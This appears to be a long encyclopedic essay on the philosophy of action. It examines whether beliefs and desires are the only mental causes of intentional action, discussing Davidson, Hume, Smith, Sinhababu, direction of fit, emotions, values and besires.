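# Do beliefs and desires account for every mental cause of action?

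## The belief-desire model and what would count as an exception

The belief-desire model, a theory in the philosophy of action, holds that everything a person does on purpose is caused by a desire for some end together with a belief that the action would serve that end. Its defenders are often called Humeans, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. Critics have proposed further causes, including values, intentions, emotions and habits. Whether any of these should be added to beliefs and desires depends on exactly what the model claims and what would count as a counterexample.

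The modern version goes back to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, whose 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" opens the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In Davidson's example, someone at home flips a light switch because they want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson calls this belief-desire pair the "primary reason" for the action. Unknown to the person, the light also alerts a prowler that someone is home. Davidson counts this as a single action with several descriptions: flipping the switch, turning on the light, and alerting the prowler. The person did the first two on purpose and the third by accident. An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, as opposed to a reflex or an accident, and the same action can be intentional under one description but not under another.

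A belief is a state that represents how things are, and it ought to change when the evidence does. A desire sets an end and disposes the agent to bring it about, though philosophers dispute what else it must involve. If a person flips a switch and the bulb has blown, they stop believing that the switch will give light, but they still want light and look for a candle. Philosophers call this contrast a difference in direction of fit: beliefs are meant to match the world, while the world is meant to be changed to match desires. The idea is usually credited to Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*. Michael Smith has based an argument for the belief-desire model on this difference. However, the metaphor only loosely describes how desires behave. Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, notes that some desires fade when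 their object is absent and that others persist while the agent is enjoying what they are for.

Davidson defined the desire half of the pair very broadly. His 1963 paper uses the term "pro attitude", which covers urges, moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions, so far as these are attitudes of the agent towards some kind of action. The agent need not approve of the end. Davidson remarks that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. This breadth makes the model easier to defend, but it also makes the claim that a desire lies behind every action less informative.

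### Reasons as causes

When Davidson wrote, many philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that reasons cause actions. One of them, A. I. Melden, discussed a driver who raises an arm before a turn. Onlookers understand the movement once they learn that it is a signal. On Melden's account, this explanation redescribes the movement and places it among familiar rules and practices, without citing a cause. Davidson accepted that giving a reason redescribes the action but thought this left something out. A driver may have a reason to signal, know how to signal and raise an arm at the right moment, yet raise it for some other reason, perhaps to wave to a friend.

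The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes that Gus can provide one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, paired with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. On Davidson's account, this means that the desire for a haircut caused the trip and the desire for soda did not. Agents can be mistaken about their own motives. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and may be wrong about which desire caused the poisoning.

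Melden's second argument is that wanting to signal a turn cannot cause the signal, because a cause must be logically independent of its effect and nobody signals a turn intentionally without wanting or intending to. The reply is that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between the things described. For example, a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun produced it, but the sun and the burn are separate things.

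Some philosophers still try to tell Larry's two reasons apart without appealing to causes, by asking what he would have done without each one. He would still have gone if he hadn't wanted soda, but would have stayed at home if he hadn't wanted a haircut. This works in the simple case, but less well if his wish for soda was strong enough to have sent him out on its own. Then he would have gone even if he hadn't wanted a haircut, although the haircut was still his reason for going. The causal view is now dominant, and the search for further mental causes of action presupposes it.

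Having a belief-desire pair does not guarantee action, since people have many pairs at once and some of them conflict. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), Neil Sinhababu proposes that motivation rises with the strength of the desire and with the agent's confidence that the action will satisfy it, and that the agent starts on whatever action has the most motivation behind it. The simplest way to write this down is as a product:

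motivational force = strength of the desire × how much the agent believes the action raises the chance of satisfying it

Suppose someone's desire to lose weight has a strength of 8 and their desire for ice cream has a strength of 3. They believe that refusing one bowl would raise their chance of losing weight by only 0.1, which gives the first desire a force of 0.8. They also believe that eating the bowl is certain to satisfy the second desire, which gives it a force of 3. Because of these beliefs, they act on the weaker desire.

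### The climber

Davidson also saw that a belief and a desire can cause the behaviour they give a reason for without that behaviour being intentional. In his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act", a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening the grip would achieve this. This belief and desire unnerve the climber so much that the climber's grip loosens. The climber had a reason to let go, but did not choose to and did not do it on purpose.

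Adding a desire to loosen the grip does not help, because that desire too might work through the climber's nerves. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causal route, but others have kept trying. In one group of proposals, the movement must be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who was letting go deliberately would open his hand further if the rope turned out to be sticky, while a climber who had merely lost his nerve would not. Harry Frankfurt required the cause to go on guiding the movement while it happens. Alfred Mele put an intention, the state of being settled on doing something, immediately before the act. Only Mele's proposal adds another kind of mental state. The other two require the cause to operate in a particular way, which might be possible with only a desire and a belief. The climber example therefore shows that the right desire and belief are not sufficient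 for intentional action, but leaves open whether a third mental state is needed.

### Necessity and completeness

The model contains two claims that people often confuse. The *necessity claim* is that every intentional action has a desire and a belief among its causes. The *completeness claim* is that no mental state other than beliefs and desires directly causes intentional action. A direct cause produces the action itself, whereas an upstream cause affects action only by producing or changing beliefs and desires. When the driver sees the turn coming, the sight of the road leads the driver to signal by producing a new belief. It is therefore an upstream cause, and the completeness claim allows any number of those. Petersson defends the completeness claim by arguing that feelings, moods and intentions either reduce to beliefs and desires or belong to some other level of explanation, and that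 there is no third element alongside the two.

The necessity claim can be true while the completeness claim is false. In what David Velleman calls "the standard story", a desire and a belief jointly cause an intention, which then causes the body to move. Every action in this story has a desire and a belief among its causes, as the necessity claim requires. But if an intention is a separate state rather than some arrangement of beliefs and desires, then the direct cause of the movement is neither a belief nor a desire, and the completeness claim is false.

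An action could also lack a belief without having a new kind of cause. Suppose a bare urge to kick a door produces the kick, with no belief about what the kick would achieve or how to do it. The necessity claim would then be false, but the only mental cause would still be a desire. On Sinhababu's formulation, desire is necessary for action, but a desire to move one's hand right now might not need a belief about means to produce the movement. A missing belief therefore wouldn't show that beliefs and desires fail to account for every mental cause of action, whereas an additional kind of cause would.

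### Four tests for an exception

A genuine exception to the completeness claim has to pass four tests.

1. The cause is mental. Random noise in the nervous system might tip a choice one way, but it would not be a mental state that the model had left out.
2. The cause is neither a belief nor a desire nor a combination of them. Greed has its own name, but a greedy man who cheats his son wants something and believes that cheating will get it.
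3. It acts directly, and not by way of the agent's beliefs and desires.
4. What it causes is an intentional action. Shivering does not qualify, and neither does the climber's slipping grip.

Someone whose computer crashes, destroying a day's work, might shout at the screen in anger. A surge of adrenaline alone would not pass the first test, but anger clearly does, because it also involves seeing something as an offence.

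Humeans disagree about whether anger passes the second test. In *Précis of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2018) treats anger as including a desire to act violently. Kicking a table satisfies that desire directly, because kicking is itself a violent act rather than a step towards one. If shouting works the same way, the part of anger that moves the person is a desire, and anger fails the test. Yip, who also defends the model, holds in *Emotions as Modulators of Desire* that emotions do not reduce to beliefs and desires, so anger passes.

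Yip's anger then fails the third test. It strengthens the desire to shout and weakens the desire to seem composed in front of colleagues, and these altered desires, together with the person's beliefs, produce the shout. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, argue for a more direct path from emotion to action. If they are right, anger passes the third test too.

The remaining question is whether the shout is an intentional action. Rosalind Hursthouse, whose examples include kicking a door out of anger, holds that most actions of this sort are intentional. Peter Carruthers agrees that emotions cause some actions directly, but in *Explaining our Actions* (2025) he denies that these actions come from decisions, and says that in that sense they are not intentional. The answer depends largely on the kind of shout. A yelp that escapes before the person can stop it looks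 like a reflex. A well-chosen insult, which the person would have held back had the boss been in the room, looks like something done on purpose, but that sort of control is also what one would expect if beliefs and desires were at work. The last two tests are therefore hard to pass together, because evidence that anger alone caused the shout tends also to be evidence that the shout was not intentional. A case could still pass both if anger caused the shout and the person's beliefs and desires did no more than let it happen.

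### Who holds what

Smith, Sinhababu, Petersson and Yip defend versions of the belief-desire model. Davidson began with beliefs and pro attitudes alone but later accepted that intentions do not reduce to them. Michael Bratman also treats intention as a distinct state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon hold that a judgment about what is good or obligatory can lead to action without a prior desire. Hursthouse, Sabine Döring, and Scarantino and Nielsen give emotions a motivating role of their own. The view that beliefs and desires are the only mental causes of action is now much less popular than the broader view that mental states cause action.

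These writers make different kinds of claims. Petersson mainly aims to describe how people think when they explain and predict what others do, using evidence from ordinary talk. Some readers take Davidson and Hursthouse to be concerned with explanation in the same way. Other writers make claims about how the mind works. Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, imagines a man named Jones who rushes to the phone after hearing the winning lottery number. Stich takes the belief-desire thesis to mean that Jones's belief and desire are literally among the causes of his dash, and that psychological laws about beliefs and desires connect them to it. Sinhababu likewise defends the model as an empirical truth about human beings that need not hold for every possible agent.

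Claims about how people explain action and claims about what causes it are tested against different evidence. In *Which actions?*, Carruthers describes a professional tennis player who says after a point that he saw heavy top-spin coming to his forehand and decided to drive the return down the line. Listeners accept this as a natural explanation. But the player had begun the stroke before becoming conscious of where the ball was going, so if "saw" and "decided" refer to conscious sight and deliberate choice, his explanation is false. That result is compatible with an account of how people explain action. On a belief-desire theory of what causes action, however, either an unconscious belief and desire caused the stroke, or the return was not an intentional action.

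## The argument that belief and desire are enough

David Hume's case for the model starts from his claim in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". People can learn what causes what by reasoning, but this moves them only if they care about the cause or the effect. In one of Hume's examples, a merchant learns how much he owes by adding up an account, but he does the sum because he wants to settle the debt.

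People often act on cool judgment, though, without feeling any passion. Hume replied that some passions are calm. They cause so little feeling that people mistake them for reason, yet custom can make them stronger than the violent ones. Someone who has saved a tenth of every salary for twenty years may feel little on payday, but on Hume's view a desire still moves them to save. This reply is hard to test, since having a calm passion can feel the same as having none. The Humean needs an argument that a desire must be present whether or not the person feels it.

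### Smith's argument from goals

Smith argued that belief and desire are enough in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and developed the argument in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). The argument is about motivating reasons, the psychological states that explain why someone acted, rather than normative reasons, which justify acting. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, a person standing on someone's foot has a normative reason to get off it. If the person stays there because they want to hurt the other and believe that this hurts, that desire and belief are their motivating reason.

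Smith's thesis is that every motivating reason consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the action would bring that end about. His argument for the desire half has three premises:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has, among other things, a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.

It follows that anyone who has a motivating reason has, among other things, a desire.

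The first premise reflects what it means to explain an action by the agent's reason. If a woman goes to the kitchen cupboard in order to get coffee, getting coffee is her goal. If she had no goal, there would be nothing to put after "in order to". Even a person who walks for the sake of walking has the goal of walking.

The second premise is about direction of fit. The woman's aim to get coffee is not a mistake just because she has none, and getting coffee would remove the mismatch between her aim and the world. In the third premise, "desire" has a broad sense, much like Davidson's "pro attitude", so it covers calm desires and ones the agent never notices.

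"Must fit" is still a metaphor, and Smith replaced it with an account of how beliefs and desires behave. Let p be the proposition that there is coffee in the cupboard. The woman opens the door and sees a bare shelf, which gives her a perception that not-p. If she believed that p, her belief tends to cease to exist, whereas a desire with the same content tends to endure and disposes her to make p true, perhaps by going to the shop.

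Smith also used this to argue against "besires", single states that some critics of Hume believe in, which represent the world as beliefs do and motivate as desires do. A besire that p would have to tend both to vanish and to endure when the agent perceived that not-p, and Smith calls that "just plain incoherent". If he is right, no belief can also be the desire that his argument requires.

The belief half of the thesis needs less defence. Wanting coffee would not lead the woman to a cupboard rather than a bathroom unless she also had some belief about where the coffee was.

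One objection is that people deciding what to do rarely think about their own desires. Someone who stops to help a stranger thinks "he needs help", and on some views the fact that he needs help is the reason that moves them. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, grants that such facts can move people, but only because of desires and beliefs in the background. He adds that some agents cannot deliberate at all, and that explaining what they do still requires psychological states.

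### Objections to direction of fit

Smith's account of how beliefs and desires behave has counterexamples for both. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, points to patients whose delusions survive all correction, and to desires that fade once people see that they won't get what they want. Amartya Sen reported that women in India typically rated their health as better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. On Law's reading, the women knew they would receive less health care and had stopped wanting it. This is an interpretation, since the ratings measure contentment. David Sobel and David Copp give a more ordinary example, a basketball fan who stops wanting his team to win as soon as it starts to lose.

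Smith wrote only that beliefs *tend* to go out of existence, and something can have a tendency without showing it. Sugar is soluble even though it won't dissolve in water already saturated with it. A delusion might likewise have the tendency while something else keeps it from going out of existence. Law answers with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the marks at their ends. A teacher who has measured the lines still believes they are equal while seeing them as unequal. Nothing is blocking a tendency to give up this belief, because there is no reason to think the belief ever had that tendency.

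The Humean could say that only trustworthy perceptions count. Law agrees that beliefs should give way to those, but this replaces a description of what beliefs do with a rule about what they ought to do. Gregory (2012), in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit*, welcomes the change and explains direction of fit in terms of norms. Law thinks this version fails too, because different norms can apply to one state. Suppose a rich man offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it. The money gives you a reason to keep the belief even though the evidence gives you a reason to drop it.

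Law's pixie example is a weaker objection than Law supposes. It gives you a reason to keep the belief, but not the goal of getting pixies onto the wall. A Humean can reply that a desire involves more than a reason to keep it, because it calls for a change in the world. But then the Humean has to say in what sense the world ought to change. In *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, Frost (2012) points out that if someone desires to murder a person out of curiosity, it doesn't follow that the world morally ought to match that desire. A belief ought to be true whatever it is about, while only some desires ought to be satisfied. Frost concludes that the two directions of fit are not mirror images and that the whole idea is "hopeless".

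Frost also finds a gap in Smith's account of how the states behave, which involves three dispositions:

- to go out of existence on a perception that not-p;
- to endure on that perception;
- to move the agent to act.

On Smith's account, a belief gives way to contrary evidence but does not itself dispose a person to act, while a desire persists despite such evidence and does dispose a person to act. A state cannot both give way to the same evidence and persist despite it, but nothing prevents a state that gives way to evidence from also disposing a person to act. Danielle Bromwich gives the example of the belief that adultery is wrong. The believer would lose this belief on meeting decisive reason to think it false, but while it lasts it disposes the believer to be faithful, which is different from trying to make adultery wrong. Because the evidence concerns whether adultery is wrong and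 the disposition is to be faithful, the belief escapes Smith's charge of incoherence.

The best Humean reply is that Bromwich has described two states that often go together. A man who becomes depressed might still believe that adultery is wrong but no longer care. If the belief can outlast the motivation, the motivation was never part of it. Anti-Humeans can deny that what he has left is quite the same belief. In *Humeanism about Motivation*, Smith (2010) identifies the deeper objection as the claim that Hume was wrong to treat belief and desire as distinct existences. The difference in their direction of fit does not settle whether he was.

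On Avery Archer's account of direction of fit, beliefs, unlike desires, can serve as premises in ordinary valid arguments. No state can both have and lack this role, so no state can have both directions of fit. But this doesn't settle the original question of whether a state with a belief's role in inference could also move someone to act.

Mary Coleman argues that no single conception of direction of fit supports every stage of Smith's defence. The three conceptions above bear this out. If direction of fit depends on how states behave, a goal plausibly has the direction of a desire, but some beliefs might also motivate. If it depends on norms, beliefs and desires are easier to tell apart, but people have many goals that no norm requires the world to match. Archer's version separates beliefs from desires by definition and implies nothing about motivation.

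Humeans can give up the image of two directions of fit. Frost notes that Smith himself, in a footnote, prefers to speak of patterns of dispositions. A goal is then a state that disposes the agent to bring something about, and so is a desire. This rescues the argument but makes its last two premises true almost by definition, so critics can object that "desire" has become a name for whatever moves people. Caroline Arruda makes a related criticism in *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (2019). She argues that Humeans often assume that desires have a special feature that lets them motivate, such as their direction of fit, and infer from this that desires are necessary for motivation. Philip Pettit, replying to Smith in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), praised Smith's paper for clarifying the debate but held that its arguments would not settle the central issue in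 the Humeans' favour.

### Does it prove completeness?

Even if every premise is true, Smith's argument supports only the necessity claim, not the completeness claim. Its conclusion is that a person with a motivating reason has a desire "among other things". An intention or a fit of anger could be one of those other things and cause the action directly. The argument also covers only what people do for reasons, so it does not apply when someone kicks a door on purpose but for no reason.

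Some Humeans deny that pure reason motivates anyone, but accept that things other than desire can. Nomy Arpaly, who describes herself as a neo-Humean, takes this position in her review of Sinhababu's book *Humean Nature* (2017) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. She allows that blind habit, some emotional responses and intentions that are not at heart desires can motivate people.

Smith departs from Hume on a different point, because he thinks that believing an action is right can produce a new desire to do it without any earlier desire behind it. Sinhababu accuses him of "betraying Hume to the Kantians", since on this view reason can create passions instead of serving them. Smith's view doesn't affect the completeness claim, because the belief causes the desire and the desire still motivates the action.

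### Sinhababu's argument from simplicity

Sinhababu defends the completeness claim, but not every statement of his theory amounts to it. In 2009 he wrote only that an action requires no mental state beyond a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. A third kind of state could still cause some actions, just as matches start some fires although a fire can start without one. In his stronger 2018 version, a person is motivated to do something if and only if they combine a desire for an end with a belief that doing it can raise the probability of that end. He also states the completeness claim itself there, writing that belief-desire pairs are the psychological causes of *all* motivation.

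He argues for it as one would for a scientific theory. Among theories that fit the evidence equally well, the best has the fewest basic kinds of explanatory entity. This standard applies to the psychology as a whole. Introducing a new mental force will often make the explanation of a single case look simpler, but a theory that did this for every case would need dozens of such forces.

Sinhababu's main example is the feeling of obligation. Suppose a man has promised to visit a friend in hospital but would rather stay at home. He goes, and feels that he is acting from duty, not desire. Kant's followers have taken such cases to show that a judgment about duty can move people without any desire. Sinhababu looks at what else the man feels and thinks about. He is anxious when it seems that he'll have to break his word, and relieved when he finds a later bus. His thoughts keep returning to his friend,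 and picturing the friend's face makes his feelings stronger. People who are afraid of spiders show the same pattern of unease, relief and attention, and their fear is an aversion, which Sinhababu counts as a kind of desire.

An anti-Humean could say that beliefs about duty also have all these effects, but that theory has two kinds of mental state with the same powers where the Humean theory has one. This is a good argument for the Humean theory when people have the feelings. But Sinhababu acknowledges that many people meet their obligations without any such feeling, and in those cases there is much less evidence of an aversion. The Humean is then extending the explanation from cases with the feeling to cases without it.

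In Stephen Darwall's example, Roberta grows up in comfort, knowing little of how other people suffer. At university she sees a film about exploited workers, is shocked, and helps to organise a boycott. Darwall holds that her new beliefs gave her a new desire. Sinhababu replies that her shock is evidence of an aversion to suffering that she already had, since a sadist would have learned the same facts from the film and enjoyed it. Arpaly finds this convincing and adds the case of a carefree woman who reads about compound interest and is suddenly anxious to save. Arpaly thinks it would be odd to suppose that this woman had never wanted financial security before. But even if Darwall were right about Roberta, her beliefs would have produced a desire, and that desire would have led her to help with the boycott. The example would then challenge Sinhababu's view of reasoning, but not the claim that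 beliefs and desires account for every mental cause of action.

The appeal to simplicity has limits. A critic's discussion notes on the book, *Neil Sinhababu* (2017), distinguish a short list of mental states from a simple explanation of what people do. If the list stays short only because the explanations become convoluted, the shorter list is not obviously better. Simplicity also decides only between theories that fit the evidence equally well. If a rat went on pressing a lever for food it no longer wanted, a theory that allowed only beliefs and desires as mental causes would have to explain that before its simplicity counted in its favour.

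### Weighing one desire against another

Sinhababu's theory also has to explain why people act on one desire and not another. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) applies the formula for motivational force to desires for and against an action, so that a person acts only if the force in favour is greater than the force against.

Suppose someone's desire for coffee has a strength of 10, and they believe walking to the café would raise their chance of getting some by 0.8. There is a dog on the way. Their desire not to be bitten has a strength of 6, and they believe the walk would raise the risk of a bite by 0.5.

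force in favour of going = 10 × 0.8 = 8

force against going = 6 × 0.5 = 3

The balance is 5 in favour of going, so they go. If they heard that the café had probably closed, and the 0.8 fell to 0.3, the two forces would be equal. If it fell any lower, they would stay at home. Bad news about the dog would not be enough to keep them there. Even if they were sure that they would be bitten if they went and safe if they stayed, the force against going would be only 6, which is less than the 8 in favour. They would have to fear being bitten more for the dog to keep them at home.

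Fear can grow without any change in belief. Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, distinguishes the lasting strength of a desire from the force it exerts at a given moment, which rises when the person sees or vividly imagines its object. The force against going might rise from 3 to more than 8 when the person sees the dog's teeth, although they already knew about the teeth. Sinhababu applies the distinction to Christine Korsgaard's example of Howard, who needs a course of injections to live past fifty. Howard knows this and agrees that a long life matters more than avoiding the needle, but he still refuses. On Sinhababu's account, his aversion to the needle exerts more force than his desire for a long life because the needle is close and easier to picture than his sixties.

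The formula depends on a measure of how strong a desire is. It explains nothing if the only way to find out how strongly someone wants coffee is to see whether they go and get it. Sinhababu can point to other signs of strength, such as how much a person enjoys the thought of getting what they want, but the signs do not always agree. Arpaly notes that some people love to daydream about things they would never do, even for a good bribe.

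Carla Bagnoli raises a different problem in *Reflective Efficacy*. Al is tempted to use up all the energy on his spaceship, but he also wants to follow a rule of equal sharing. Bagnoli argues that if strength decides every conflict, the theory cannot distinguish a desire's intensity from the authority it ought to have. This matters more for what Al should do than for what causes him to do it. The Humean can appeal to the lasting strength of Al's desires to settle what he should do, and to their force at the moment he acts to explain what he does. But a critic who thinks the rule binds Al however little he cares about it will not accept lasting strength as a substitute for authority.

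### Five replies to an exception

The case for completeness relies on explaining particular examples, so its strength depends largely on what a Humean may say about new ones. A Humean has five possible replies, each with a drawback. The man who keeps his promise to visit the hospital can illustrate them all.

1. *It is a desire.* The man's sense of duty is an aversion to breaking his word. The Humean then needs some sign of the aversion apart from the visit itself, such as anxiety or relief. Without one, a critic can fairly say that the Humean would have found a desire whatever the man had done.

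2. *It is a belief.* His sense of duty is the belief that he owes his friend a visit. This leaves the Humean looking for a separate desire to go with it. Bromwich argues that people can answer questions simply because they believe the answer. Sinhababu replies that being asked a question can make people uneasy about being unhelpful or saying something false. That is plausible when a stranger asks for directions. It is less so when someone alone on the sofa calls out an answer to a television quiz, though they may want to show themselves that they know it.

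3. *It is a combination.* The man wants not to do wrong and believes that staying at home would be wrong. Sinhababu analyses intentions as combinations too, and does the same for choosing which reason to act on. Kieran Setiya gives the example of an author who could write a book for satisfaction or for a kind of immortality, and who decides which it will be. On Sinhababu's account, the author has a further desire about which desire to act on, and it blocks the other one. He supports this with the case of Jane, a poor woman who would like to marry a king for his kindness and not his money. She can't, because she doesn't want a kind husband enough for that alone to move her. The cost is extra machinery. The critic in the discussion notes asks how one desire blocks another, and suspects that Sinhababu has invented the mechanism to save the theory.

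4. *It acts upstream.* The man pictures his friend's disappointed face, and this makes him want to go more. Here the Humean takes on a prediction: if the man's beliefs and desires had stayed the same, the picture would have made no difference. Vivid images make this awkward, because on Sinhababu's account they increase the momentary force of a desire and can leave its lasting strength as it was. If a desire is the lasting state, the image looks like a third influence on the action. To avoid this, the Humean has to treat a change in force as a change in the desire.

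5. *It is not an action.* Perhaps the man visits every Tuesday, and his feet took him there while he was thinking about something else. The more behaviour the Humean sets aside in this way, the less the theory covers, and if only what belief-desire pairs cause counts as action, the completeness claim is true by definition. The Humean therefore needs an independent test of whether the man acted on purpose. An obvious one is whether he would have turned back on hearing that his friend had gone home, but that is also a test of whether his beliefs and desires were guiding him.

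## Whether values are beliefs, desires or something else

People often want things they do not value. An alcoholic may crave a drink while thinking that staying sober matters far more. Gary Watson emphasized this gap in "Free Agency" (1975). Sayre-McCord and Smith write in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that Watson held that people act freely when the desires they act on agree with their judgments of what is worth doing. If such a judgment can move someone against all their desires, the belief-desire model may leave out a cause.

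Many examples of the gap between valuing something and being moved by it don't show that beliefs and desires leave out a cause of action. When an alcoholic drinks against her better judgment, which philosophers call weakness of will, what she values fails to move her. Similarly, a depressed man may see that it would be good to visit his sister and still stay in bed. Both cases suggest that valuing something differs from being moved by it, but in neither case does the value cause what the person does. The critic needs a case in which someone acts on a value despite a competing desire.

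David Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, gives an example on his opponents' behalf. Your department must choose between two job candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is an old friend, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing Meane would be good, all things considered.

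Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold. You feel enthusiastic about having Neiss as a colleague but not about hiring the best candidate, yet "nobody ever said that only the warm desires can move us". Hume made the same point about calm passions, and Lewis's version is just as hard to test. Whether the Humean needs the cold desire depends on what valuing is.

### What valuing might be

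One proposal is that to value something is to have a desire about one's own desires. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a desire is truly a person's own if they want it to lead them to act. He later added that they must have no still higher desire that conflicts with this one. If an alcoholic wants a drink but does not want that desire to lead her to act, then on this proposal she does not value drinking. Frankfurt meant his idea to explain freedom and later argued that it could not explain valuing, but other philosophers have used it to do so.

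Sayre-McCord and Smith, the same Michael Smith who defends the Humean theory, think this leaves something out. Suppose a woman wants revenge and wants that desire to prevail, but also thinks she would lose both desires if she reflected calmly. It would be odd to say that she values revenge. On their view, she lacks the belief that revenge is good.

Smith had earlier argued that valuing is just a belief of this kind. He and Sayre-McCord now reject that view too, because someone who believes that opera is good but has no desire for it does not value it. On their own account, a person values something when they both desire it and believe that it is good. The depressed man may therefore have stopped valuing his sister's company, even if he still believes that it is good.

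The mixed account explains what valuing is without settling which part of it causes action. When the alcoholic turns down a drink, her desire to stay sober and her belief that refusing will keep her sober might be enough to make her refuse. Her further belief that sobriety is good might have no effect. People can act without such a belief. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that Jim is someone's property and that helping him makes things worse. Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally without regarding it or its consequences as desirable.

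Values also seem to last longer than whims. Sayre-McCord and Smith distinguish a desire's strength at a given moment from its stability over time. Someone might want to watch late-night films as much as they want to play the guitar, yet only the desire to play the guitar would survive reflection and new information. A student who comes home from college as a vegetarian socialist, then as a vegan communist, and later as a meat-eating libertarian may have strong ideals each time but no stable ones. Stable desires are part of a person's character, but stability is not enough to make a desire a value, because an addiction is stable too. Nor does stability show that values are something other than desires, since a stable desire is still a desire.

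Michael Bratman's proposal is harder to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. He holds that a desire becomes a person's own through a policy of treating it as a source of reasons when deciding what to do. Someone might, for example, adopt a policy of giving weight to their wish to see old friends. Such a policy is a kind of intention, and Bratman thinks a person can have it without believing that the wish provides a reason. Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that this position is stable. If the person thinks the wish provides no reason, the policy hardly makes it one of their values. If the policy rules out that thought, adopting it seems to amount to believing that the wish provides a reason.

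### Can an evaluative belief move someone by itself?

An evaluative belief is a belief that something is good or that one ought to do it. If valuing is or includes such a belief, perhaps the belief can lead to action without the help of a desire. Thomas Nagel prepared the ground for this view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) by distinguishing two sorts of desire. Unmotivated desires, such as hunger, just come over people, while motivated desires arise because people see a reason for something. Suppose you don't want any milk today but go to the shop because you believe you will want some tomorrow. You want to go, but on Nagel's view this desire need not come from an earlier desire.

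How much a motivated desire threatens the Humean view depends on what the desire does. If your belief about tomorrow produces a desire and the desire sends you to the shop, the belief is an earlier cause of your action, and both the necessity claim and the completeness claim can still be true. But Nagel thought that some motivated desires are not separate causes. On his view, people say you want to go to the shop simply because you are going there for a reason. If he is right, the belief moved you by itself and the necessity claim is false. The completeness claim can still be true, because the only mental cause was a belief.

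Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, argues that someone who believes they ought to do something can reasonably do it without the help of a desire. He contrasts this with taking an umbrella because it is raining. Whether that is reasonable depends on what else is in the person's mind, such as a wish to stay dry.

Smith replies to Nagel that your belief about tomorrow gives you a normative reason to buy milk, but not a motivating one. Gibbons suspects that this makes the Humean theory empty. If a trip to the shop counts as intentional only when a desire caused it, the theory amounts only to the claim that "reasons that involve desires involve desires".

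That complaint is fair against a Humean who makes the theory true by definition. But Gibbons reads the Humean theory as a claim about which mental steps are reasonable, not as a claim about what causes human action. Even if he is right that the step from "I ought to" to action is reasonable without a desire, people might still take that step only when they have a desire.

Suppose two people both believe that they will want milk tomorrow, but only one goes to the shop. A Humean would say that the one who goes cares about tomorrow and the other doesn't. An anti-Humean can say that the one who goes is disposed to act on such reasons, and that this disposition is no more a desire than a disposition to draw valid conclusions is. The two sides agree about what each person does but disagree about whether the disposition should be called a desire.

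In *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, Bromwich (2009) argues that every belief can motivate. She describes Margot, who is supposed to believe that flatback turtles are an endangered marine species. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head, though she has no wish to deceive anyone. She later says she hadn't realised any marine turtles were dying out, and when she opens an article on flatbacks, she has no idea what it will say about their survival. It is hard to see in what sense Margot believes they are endangered. Bromwich concludes that believing something involves being disposed to act, think, feel and expect as if it were true.

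A Humean can accept nearly all of this. Beliefs dispose people to act, but what they lead people to do depends on what those people want. Margot has no desire to lie, but Bromwich's description is compatible with her having an ordinary desire to give a helpful answer. If she had that desire, it and her belief would together explain a nod.

Depression is a harder test for Bromwich. Smith argues that it can remove all of a person's motivation while leaving their view of what is good intact. Bromwich replies that we observe only that depressed people *say* they still believe they ought to act. She cites clinical studies that found depression also distorts thinking, so that people see themselves, their surroundings and their future too negatively. They may have lost the belief, or their full understanding of it, along with the motivation.

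This weakens Smith's example, but it doesn't show that the missing motivation was part of the belief. The depressed man may expect that his sister won't be pleased to see him. On Sinhababu's formula, that expectation would reduce his motivation even if he wanted to please her as much as ever. A better test would be a depressed man who was as confident as before that the visit was good and would go well, but had no inclination to go.

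### States that are both belief and desire

The case of the depressed man also bears on whether values are besires, which would be single states that are both beliefs and desires. If his value were a besire, he could not lose the motivation while keeping the belief. The besire theorist must therefore say, as Bromwich does, that his belief has changed too.

*Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023) surveys philosophers who accept states that play the roles of both belief and desire. Kieran Setiya treats these states, called besires, as a third kind of state, while Alex Gregory holds that desires are beliefs about what one has reason to do. The paper argues against such states, using Avery Archer's example of someone who wants to smoke but believes they have no reason to. If the desire to smoke is a belief that one has a reason to smoke, this person holds contradictory beliefs.

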